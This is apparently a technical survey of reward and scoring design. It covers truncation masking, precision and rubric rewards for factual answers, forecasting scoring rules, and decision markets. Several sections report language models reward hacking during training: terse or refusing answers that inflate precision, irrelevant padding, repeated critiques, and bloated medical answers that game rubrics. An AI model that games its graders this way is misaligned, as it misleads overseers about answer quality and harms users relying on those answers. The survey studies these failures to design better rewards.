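The length limit determines how often unfinished responses are wrongly labeled as failures. Suppose a short limit cuts off 40% of responses, and half of those would have been right with more room. Scoring them all as failures mislabels 20% of the batch. If a long limit cuts off 5%, mostly endless repetition, and only a tenth of those would have been right, scoring them as failures mislabels 0.5%. Masking can therefore help much more at 8K than at 32K, which fits the results of both Liu, Yang and colleagues and Liu, Liu and colleagues.

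A large share of truncated responses also makes masking riskier, because the mask discards more of each batch and the model would gain more by finishing. That may be part of why He, Liu and colleagues found no benefit from masking at 8K, where about 40% of responses were truncated, while Liu, Yang and colleagues found a benefit with about 30% truncated. But the difference is modest, and the training questions also differed. For the 8K stage, Liu, Yang and colleagues chose fairly simple problems, most of which DeepSeek-R1 could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. If correct answers fit well within the limit, reinforcing them teaches the model to write less, even when the mask leaves truncated responses out of the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues did find that models trained with a mask at 8K wrote shorter responses.

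Masking unfinished responses removes an incentive to finish, and a length penalty restores it, so results from recipes that use both provide little evidence about masking alone. Measured accuracy also depends on the test's length limit. When the test uses the training limit, accuracy falls directly if fewer responses finish, but with a high enough limit almost every response finishes and this drop in accuracy disappears.

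Short limits may also have lasting effects. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the 8K stage lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 48.4% to 44.6%. The model then reached 56.7% at 16K, compared with 51.8% for one that had skipped the 8K stage. On programming problems, by contrast, Li, Huang and colleagues found that models trained long enough under a short limit recovered little when the limit rose.

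### Credit for the finished part

Both masking and failure scores discard whatever an unfinished response got right. If every response to a question exceeds the token limit, failure scores don't help either, because all the rewards are equal. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, call this "reward starvation". They put three problems in each prompt, with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens, and reward the fraction of the problems answered correctly. A response that solves the first problem and runs out of tokens on the second earns a third of the credit.

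Because the denominator is always three, the model can't raise its score by skipping hard problems. It does have to divide its tokens carefully. Extra reasoning that raises the chance of solving one problem from 60% to 75% isn't worthwhile if it leaves too few tokens for another that the model had a 40% chance of solving. The training code must not mask unfinished responses, since that would discard the partial credit.

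Over 1,000 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy reward rose from 0.14 to 0.51, while its responses shortened from about 6,900 tokens to 5,000. Each step used 79% fewer tokens than a step of training on single problems with a 32K limit. On nine mathematics benchmarks with one problem per prompt, average accuracy rose from 68.8% before training to 69.7% after. This comparison doesn't show whether the method improves accuracy as much as training with the 32K limit would.

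## Scoring only the claims a response makes

A long answer can be partly right, so researchers often score it claim by claim. They use a language model to split the response into short factual claims and check each one against search results or a reference text. If the evidence supports F of the T claims, the response's factual precision is F/T.

This average doesn't count claims the model leaves out. A response that states one safe fact scores 1.00, while one that states fifty facts and gets two wrong scores 0.96. Readers can see when a model refuses to answer a whole question, but they may not notice when it omits a fact.

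*FActScore* (2023), which introduced a widely used version of the metric, averages precision only over the prompts that a model answers. It acknowledges that a model can score higher by abstaining too often or by giving fewer facts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods for improving factuality. One method, FAITH, trains on short answers, and the resulting model replied in a word or a sentence. On requests for biographies, it had the highest precision, 0.374, but averaged only 0.4 supported facts per response, while the original model had a precision of 0.351 and averaged 12. Precision can also depend heavily on how empty responses are scored. On more general factual requests, the FAITH model's precision was 0.101 when responses with no claims scored zero and 0.781 when they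 were excluded.

### Training on precision

In the Meta study *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to reason before answering factual questions. They first sampled ten responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Across six benchmarks, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision should produce such a fall, though some of it may come from the new reasoning format.

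For the reinforcement learning that followed, they designed a reward with three terms:

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge model prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero when a response makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. Without the third term, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article for every question. Something close to this happened in an early experiment, when Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

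The table shows the results for different weights. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a separate judge, GPT-4o, picked the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported facts | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
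| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points. The number of supported facts also rose, so the model didn't gain precision by stating only a few safe facts. But the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model including facts that were less relevant to the question.

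The arithmetic of the reward helps explain this. As with accuracy over answered questions, adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is above the current score, which is 0.73 for 30 supported claims out of 40. The model can therefore gain by dropping a claim it is only 50% sure of, or by adding one that is almost certainly true. General statements about the topic are an easy source of such claims. The extra 1 in the denominator also lowers the scores of very short answers, so a single supported claim scores 0.50, while fifty claims with two errors score 0.94. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this term rewards more claims at any fixed precision, even without the separate term for detail.

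At λ = 0.01 the detail term has very little effect. For a response with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim adds about 0.006 through the precision term and 0.0003 through the detail term. Some of the difference between the second and third rows may therefore be chance variation between training runs. At λ = 0.1 the detail term lowers the confidence needed for another claim to raise the expected reward from 73% to about 65%, which fits the rise in both supported and unsupported claims in the last row.

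Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%. Chen and colleagues chose precision plus relevance for their main model, so their headline results come from a reward with no detail term.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this work with a tenth of the published training. Precision rose slightly and the number of supported facts fell, but such a short run is weak evidence about the full-length one. However, 36% of their model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims even when the reward included the relevance term. The untrained model also makes irrelevant claims, and removing them lowered its precision on biographies from 0.351 to 0.283. The true drop is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the automatic filter's removals.

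### When every claim has to be right

A stricter reward makes short answers much more attractive. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a long response a reward of 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small penalties for formatting errors and thin content. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a response with ten claims has an 82% chance of earning the reward, and one with fifty claims has a 36% chance.

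The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The questions in FACTS Grounding are about a supplied document, while the other two benchmarks test the model's own knowledge.

| Benchmark | Fully supported responses, before and after (%) | Claims per response, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 47.1 → 79.4 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| LongFact | 38.0 → 73.0 | 22.6 → 14.7 |
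| FActScore biographies | 5.0 → 44.2 | 16.6 → 8.0 |

The share of individual claims that were right also rose on all three, so the model was not just making fewer claims of the same quality. The biography result is harder to interpret because the trained model refused about 30% of those requests, and a response with no claims counts as fully correct. Refusals could account for around 30 of the 44 points.

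Wang and colleagues describe overly brief or uninformative answers as a common form of reward hacking in their experiments, and they tried two other ways to prevent it. One gave a bonus when a judge, ignoring accuracy, found the response more informative than the original model's. This barely changed the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The other rewarded the ratio of claims in the response to claims in the original model's response. The model wrote more, but its accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared on all three benchmarks. This ratio counts both true and false claims, whereas the detail term used by Chen and colleagues counts only supported claims.

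### Rubrics and free content

Designers can instead write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. A common reward is the weighted share of rubric items that the response covers. This measures recall, so leaving out a listed item now lowers the reward, but adding unlisted content usually doesn't. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items. A ten-sentence answer that covers eight of them scores 0.8. If the model adds forty sentences of unrequested advice, the score is still 0.8, or 0.9 if one of those sentences happens to cover a ninth item.

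Rubrics can include penalties, but most of their weight goes to things that should be present. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded content that was present. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were correct or that something undesirable was absent. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a strong grader to limit the effect of grading errors. Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

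*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's medical answers and measuring how a rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, but neither effect was larger than that of a harmless paraphrase. Training on this reward raised the model's rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on physician-written criteria that it had not trained on from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physician-written criteria was still only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The harm also depends on the task, because the same kind of reward improved creative writing.

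In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced both failures in one model by changing only the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for writing only supported sentences, for covering a rubric of key points, or for both, with a small bonus for relevance.

| Reward | Fully supported responses (%) | Coverage score | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
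| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3 | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved on the untrained model in both respects, though by less than each separate reward improved its own target.

### FORK

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combine recall and precision in a reward called FORK. A grader model splits the response into units of about a sentence each and decides whether each unit is both necessary and factually correct. Precision P is the share of units that pass both tests, and recall R is the usual weighted coverage of the rubric. The reward is:

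(1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, and values of β above 1 give more weight to recall.

The rubric also determines which units are necessary. The units that address a rubric item split one credit equally, and a unit is necessary if its credit reaches a minimum set by the grader. Suppose a rubric has two items, advice to call an ambulance and advice to give the patient no food. A response that covers each in one sentence and adds a sentence about vitamins has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so with β = 1 its reward is 0.80. If the response gives the ambulance advice three times, each of those sentences gets a third of a credit. With a minimum of 0.5, all three count as unnecessary, so precision falls to 1/5 and the reward to 0.33.

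Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with FORK and several alternatives. For the win rate below, GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without access to the rubric.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
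| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The coverage reward made responses almost four times as long and halved the share of useful, correct sentences. FORK lowered recall by 3.2 points and more than doubled precision. With β = 1.25, the model matched the coverage reward's recall of 35.8% and had a precision of 49.0%. On science questions, where the coverage reward had done less damage, a FORK model had a win rate of 61.5%, compared with 38.6%.

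The two general criteria in the third row required every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They made little difference, perhaps because they were only two items in a long list. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed averaged 26 items per prompt. In FORK, by contrast, precision affects the whole score. At the recall and precision that the coverage reward produced, one more point of precision raises the β = 1 score about twice as much as one more point of recall. A simple average would weight the two equally at any level, and when Ryu and colleagues tried it, recall fell to 26.2%.

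A judge's overall preference did nearly as well as FORK on win rate, so avoiding bloated answers doesn't require scoring individual sentences. FORK's main advantage was higher recall and precision.

### What a combined score still misses

A score that combines precision and recall can account for both the facts a response omits, which precision misses, and the claims it adds beyond the list, which recall misses. This works only if recall is measured against the right facts. One common measure of recall, used by Amatya and colleagues, divides the number of supported claims by a target K and caps the result at 1. With K = 20, the harmonic mean of precision and recall is about 0.10 for the response with one safe fact and 0.98 for the one with fifty facts and two errors. This reverses the original ranking, but the measure doesn't check relevance, so twenty true facts about immigration law would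 still earn full recall on a question about Leon Wildes.

A checklist of specific facts avoids this problem but can mishandle facts that aren't on it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its checklist from facts that the original model could already state and that Wikipedia supports. On one benchmark, rewarding only truthfulness raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369. Adding the checklist to the reward raised recall to 0.681 and lowered precision to 0.552. But a response loses no checklist reward for omitting an important fact that the original model didn't know. In FORK, by contrast, a correct and useful sentence can count as unnecessary if the rubric leaves out its subject.

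A model can also game a combined score by repeating itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that matched human ones. When rewarded for recall, the model wrote too many critiques. When the reward combined precision and recall, it eventually learned to repeat identical critiques, and the researchers had to tell the grader to check for duplicates. FORK's shared credits discourage such repetition. Copying is harder to catch, because a sentence copied from a source is well supported by definition. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats copying as a way to hack rewards based on checking each statement against its source, and notes that trivially true claims also inflate factuality scores.

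Most of these scores also give every claim the same weight. If a twenty-sentence medical answer gets one sentence wrong, its precision is 0.95 whether the error is a date or a fatal dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related rubric items and giving credit for a group only if the response satisfies every item and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on physician-written criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, but the untrained model scored 54.1. Extra material could still earn credit in other groups, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

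## Forecasts scored only on some questions or some outcomes

Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but only if the outcome doesn't affect which questions are scored. If it does, an exaggerated forecast can score better. Letting forecasters choose their own questions can also distort a ranking, even if every forecast is honest.

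### When the outcome decides what counts

Suppose a developer trains a model to forecast floods, and the true chance of a flood is 10% in every case. The training records include every flood but only 20% of the cases without one. A model that reports probability p then has an expected Brier loss per case of:

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × 0.2 × p²

This expected loss is lowest where 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18p, so the best report is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%. Its expected loss is 0.064, compared with 0.083 for the honest report of 10%. With complete records, the honest report would have the lower loss, 0.090 compared with 0.156. If the developer knows that only 20% of non-floods are recorded, counting each recorded one five times restores the weight from 0.18 to 0.9 and makes 10% the best report again. If the records contain only floods, reweighting can't correct the loss, and the best report is 100%.

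Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, credit the general result to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. Take a proper score S₀(F, y) for a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, and multiply it by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the outcomes have true density g, the expected score is:

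∫ w(y) g(y) S₀(F, y) dy

Dividing w(y)g(y) by its total gives a new density:

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

The expected weighted score is therefore a constant times the expected S₀ if outcomes followed f. Since S₀ is proper, the forecaster does best by reporting f, which differs from g unless the weight is constant. In the flood example, the weight is 1 for a flood and 0.2 otherwise, so the best forecast is again 36%.

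When people judge forecasts only after an extreme event, always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy, and a forecaster who gave an honest low probability looks incompetent. Lerch and colleagues call this the "forecaster's dilemma". After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

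To measure the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports the correct distribution. A second knows only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", knows as much as the first but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The log score in the table is the negative logarithm of the density the forecast assigned to the outcome. Lower is better in every column.

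| Forecast | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% of outcomes | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run only | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.06, of which only a third comes from the predictable part. The correct forecast is therefore too low by about 1.4 on average, while the extremist is too high by only about 1.1. This reversal requires a fair amount of noise, because when the outcome is highly predictable, the correct forecast scores better even on the largest outcomes.

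Scoring only some outcomes also changed the ranking of real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a flexible model, whose parameters and volatility change over time, had a better average log score than a simple model with fixed parameters (0.83 against 1.04, where lower is better). In the roughly one-tenth of quarters when growth was below 0.1%, the simple model scored better, 1.63 against 2.02. That is only about eleven quarters, so luck may have contributed. More oddly, when only high-inflation quarters counted, all four models seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

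### Emphasising extremes without selecting them

A score can emphasise extreme outcomes and still count every case. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below a threshold z, calculates its Brier score, and adds up these scores over all thresholds. Gneiting and Ranjan's threshold-weighted version gives some thresholds more weight:

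∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The total is proper because each Brier score in the sum is proper and the weight depends on the threshold, which the designer fixes in advance. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, the extremist scores 0.575 in the simulation and the correct forecast 0.018, because exaggeration now worsens the score whenever nothing extreme happens. In the growth data, the flexible model regains its lead, 0.052 against 0.062. According to *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), a guide to software for such scores, any proper scoring rule can be given a weighted version.

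These scores work poorly when extreme events are too rare. If no outcome in the test data passes the threshold, the best score goes to whichever forecast gave extremes the lowest probability, even if that probability was far too low. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad ones. However, a later paper, *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, reports that tests have more statistical power when they use censored scores, which treat all outcomes outside the region of interest as a single event but still check the probability given to that event.

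Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious fix for point forecasts, which give a single number. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) provides one by splitting the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values. To minimise either part on average, a forecaster can do no better than report its true expected value. Suppose the split is at 20 mm of rain. If the forecast is 10 mm and 30 mm falls, the squared error is 400, of which 100 goes to the high part. If the forecast is 30 mm and 10 mm falls, 300 of the 400 goes to the high part. The high part therefore penalises false alarms strongly, while a score restricted to days of heavy rain would ignore them.

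Anyone who only wants to check for bias can group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that predicts average daily sales for thousands of items. Every item that sold nothing had a predicted average above zero, so even a perfect forecast looks too high for those items. It also tends to look too low for the best sellers. Grouping by forecast removes this apparent bias, since items with a predicted average of ten should sell ten on average. But a forecaster who predicts the store-wide average for every item also passes this check, so it can't show how informative the forecasts are.

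Forecasters can also manipulate the selection of cases if it depends on their forecasts and they know the rule. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares two systems only when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm of rain or more. Suppose system A forecasts 5 mm, and system B, which sees A's forecast first, expects 14 mm. B gains by forecasting 20 mm, because this brings the case into the comparison and 20 is still closer to 14 than 5 is. If only A's forecasts determine which cases count, B has no reason to misreport, but A can avoid every comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

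### When forecasters choose their questions

On most forecasting platforms, people choose which questions to answer. An honest forecaster who gives a probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 at 95% and 0.25 at 50%. Lower scores are better, so ranking people by average score favours those who answer only nearly certain questions.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, calculate which questions a forecaster should skip to protect their average score. Someone with an average of 0.09 should answer only questions with a probability below 10% or above 90%, even if they know every probability exactly. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will make that average worse whatever happens, because even the better outcome scores above 0.09. As the average improves, the range of questions worth answering shrinks, just as it does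 for a model trained on selective risk alone. The uncertain questions that forecasters skip may be the ones a decision-maker most needs help with.

### Scoring against the crowd

Platforms can adjust for question difficulty by subtracting the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the true probability is q and the crowd forecasts c, an honest forecaster who knows q expects a relative score of −(c − q)², where lower is better. The unavoidable part of both scores, q(1 − q), cancels out, so near-certain questions no longer give forecasters an advantage.

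Averaging relative scores still rewards forecasters for selecting questions, because they gain the most where the crowd is most wrong. Sempere gives the example of a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. Correcting the crowd's forecast from 3% to nearly zero matters a great deal in practice but improves the relative score by less than 0.002. Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering this question would worsen their averages. Sempere suggests multiplying the scores on important questions.

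When relative scores are added up, forecasters have no reason to avoid small corrections, because a skipped question contributes zero and any expected improvement on the crowd raises their expected total. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for the platform Good Judgment Open, defended relative scores in an online exchange with Sempere. The developer argued that they direct people to questions where they can improve the crowd's forecast, and that getting people to take part at all is a much bigger problem than question choice.

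The developer also argued that copying the crowd earns nothing. That is true when the benchmark is the score of the crowd's combined forecast, but some platforms use the average of the individual scores. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast can't lose under that benchmark and gains whenever people disagree. Suppose one person says 20% and another 60%, and a newcomer copies the average, 40%. If the event happens, the newcomer's Brier score is 0.36 and the others average 0.40. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.16 and 0.20. Either way, the newcomer is ahead by 0.04 without adding any information.

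Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments with cash prizes, uses a benchmark of this sort. Its *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Higher scores are better. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions to prevent copying.

Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their Peer scores and gives 0 for a question they skip. Prizes are proportional to the square of that sum, and a negative sum earns nothing. This rewards participation as well as skill. A forecaster who averages +5 on 20 questions totals 100, while one who averages +2 on 60 questions totals 120 and wins a prize 1.44 times as large. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an AI forecaster ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). It also ranked 33rd among the 54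 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it was in that group. Its percentile among all entrants therefore reflects participation as much as accuracy.

Squaring the total also favours risk. A guaranteed total of 100 gives a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 180 gives an average square of 16,200, although its average total is only 90. Metaculus says its method is essentially proper with enough independent questions, because luck then has less effect on the total. Sempere and Lawsen found a related problem with prizes for the top few places. In a simulated tournament with five questions and 30 other players, a forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Misreporting uncertainty on two questions raised this to 17.3%.

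### Filling gaps and weighting coverage

Sempere and Lawsen propose requiring forecasters to answer every question, or assuming that they agree with the crowd's median on any question they skip. Averaging scores over all the questions then removes the benefit of avoiding uncertain ones. This creates the same incentives as adding up scores relative to the median, since a forecaster who skips a question or copies the median gets the same score as the median on that question. An independent forecast that agrees with the median therefore gets no credit, although it makes the crowd's forecast more trustworthy. Forecasting first also gets no special reward.

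A platform can instead multiply a forecaster's reward by coverage. Until March 2024, Metaculus based prizes on e^score × coverage, where the score was a sum relative to the median and coverage was the average share of each question's open period during which the entrant had a forecast in place. This penalised skipping questions but also rewarded copying. Someone who answered half the questions could double their reward by copying the median on the rest, which would leave their score almost unchanged.

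Coverage weighting can also bring back the forecaster's dilemma. In 2021, Good Judgment Open weighted each Brier score by the share of the time the question was open that the forecaster had a forecast in place, and questions closed when they resolved. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question that stays open for a year unless an event with a 10% chance happens within the first two weeks. A forecast held only for those two weeks gets full weight if the event happens but 2/52 of the weight if it doesn't. The best report is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%.

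Dividing by the question's scheduled length fixes this, because the outcome no longer changes the weight. Metaculus does so by scoring the time after an early resolution as zero. Good Judgment, which runs the platform with the flaw, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during an earlier US government forecasting programme, where other participants voted against correcting it.

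### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, has to compare entrants who answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that its original ranking by plain Brier scores stopped working once the question sets differed. The institute now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the entrants' scores. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for these the main leaderboard's estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*.

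In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of question choice. Across 423,396 forecasts, Dominus found that when the market's squared error was 1 unit higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.67 higher. The market's error isn't known in advance, but its price is, and the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. The average forecaster's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain prices, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An entrant who could choose questions would therefore prefer uncertain ones, whereas a plain Brier average rewards choosing the more certain ones.

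The superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, answered their questions in July 2024, while the AI systems have answered different questions since. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the adjusted comparison is an extrapolation rather than a head-to-head test. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but its description is accurate. The different mix of questions seems to matter little, at least for the market questions. When Dominus corrected for it, the superforecasters' lead over the market changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

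Statistical models can also treat question choice as evidence of skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and built this into a model of forecasting ability (*A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, 2017). This may improve the ability estimates, but if a platform ranked people by those estimates, they could raise their estimated ability just by answering more questions.

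### Missing forecasts in AI contests

ForecastBench lists only models that have answered at least 95% of the questions, and it replaces each missing forecast with 50%. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome. A forecaster that reports accurate probabilities never expects a worse score than that, so it gains nothing by skipping questions. An overconfident model could gain by skipping, since its expected score is about 0.45 if it forecasts 95% when the true chance is 50%. But it can skip at most 5% of the questions and still be listed.

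Copying the market price remains a good strategy on the market questions, because the contest shows forecasters a price from ten days before the deadline. ForecastBench reports results on the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Dominus calculates that submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. Three-quarters of the 273 entries scored no higher, while the superforecasters scored 75.6. A respectable score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast without a market to copy.

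Metaculus (2026) runs a tournament for AI forecasters three times a year, with 300–500 questions and a $50,000 prize pool each season. Under its standard tournament rules, an unanswered question scores 0, the same as an average performance against the other entrants. A bot that can tell which questions it is likely to do worse than average on therefore gains by skipping them. To compare bots with professional forecasters, Metaculus has the professionals answer a subset of the bots' questions and scores the two teams head to head. The professionals had won every such comparison when *AI forecasting in 2026* was published.

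## When only the chosen action or the observed episode is scored

A company asks an adviser how likely each of two projects is to succeed, takes the one that looks better, and pays the adviser for accuracy. It never learns how the rejected project would have done, so it can score only the forecast for the project it chose, and the adviser's own forecasts determine which project that is.

Suppose project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has 10%. If the adviser reports both honestly, the company takes A and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the adviser puts A at 5% instead, the company takes B, and the honest forecast for B has an expected loss of only 0.09. The lie about A adds nothing to the adviser's loss because the company never tries A, but it lowers the company's chance of success from 50% to 10%.

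The adviser doesn't always gain by lying. An honest forecast of a chance q has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q). If the better project has chance a and the worse one has chance b, the difference between their losses is:

a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)(1 − a − b)

This is positive only when a + b is less than 1. If the chances of success are 90% and 60%, the better project is also the more predictable one, so the adviser scores best by being honest. The conflict arises when both projects will probably fail, because the adviser then scores best if the company chooses the one more likely to fail.

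Other symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike, have the same flaw. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example using the logarithmic score, where higher is better, and two actions with 50% and 25% chances of success. Honest reports earn an expected score of −0.69, while understating the better action's chance earns −0.56. Hudson also cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric rule can reliably make a lone adviser honest if the decision maker always takes the best-looking action. The company could avoid the problem by letting the adviser choose the project and paying the adviser a share of the benefit, but then it would have to quantify everything it cares about.

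### Giving every action a chance

Decision markets face this problem with many forecasters at once. Traders forecast the results of each possible action, and the decision maker then chooses one of the actions. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, trace the bad incentive to the forecasts for unchosen actions, which nobody can check. They propose giving every action some chance of selection and dividing the chosen action's score by its chance.

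Suppose the decision maker takes action j with probability φ_j, and the score of the forecast for that action is divided by φ_j when the action is taken. If the expected score before division is s_j, the forecast contributes φ_j × s_j/φ_j = s_j to the expected total. The selection probabilities cancel, so forecasters gain nothing by changing them. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that the expected payoff is the same as in a set of separate prediction markets that always pay out.

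Suppose the company takes the better-looking project 90% of the time and the other 10%. An honest adviser then expects a total loss of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Reporting 5% for A raises the expected loss on A to about 0.45 and the total to 0.54, even though the company will then probably take B. The decision maker needs to know these probabilities to calculate the scores, but forecasters only need to trust that none is zero.

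To keep the adviser honest, the company must sometimes take the worse project, which in the example lowers its overall chance of success from 50% to 46%. It could take the worse-looking project less often, but the rare scores would then become enormous. If B succeeds after the adviser gave it a 10% chance, the Brier loss is 0.81. Dividing by the chance of selecting B gives 8.1 if that chance is 10%, and 810 if it is 0.1%. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, warn that small selection probabilities bring highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the decision maker. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and that a model trained this way needs vast amounts of data to learn about actions that are almost never taken.

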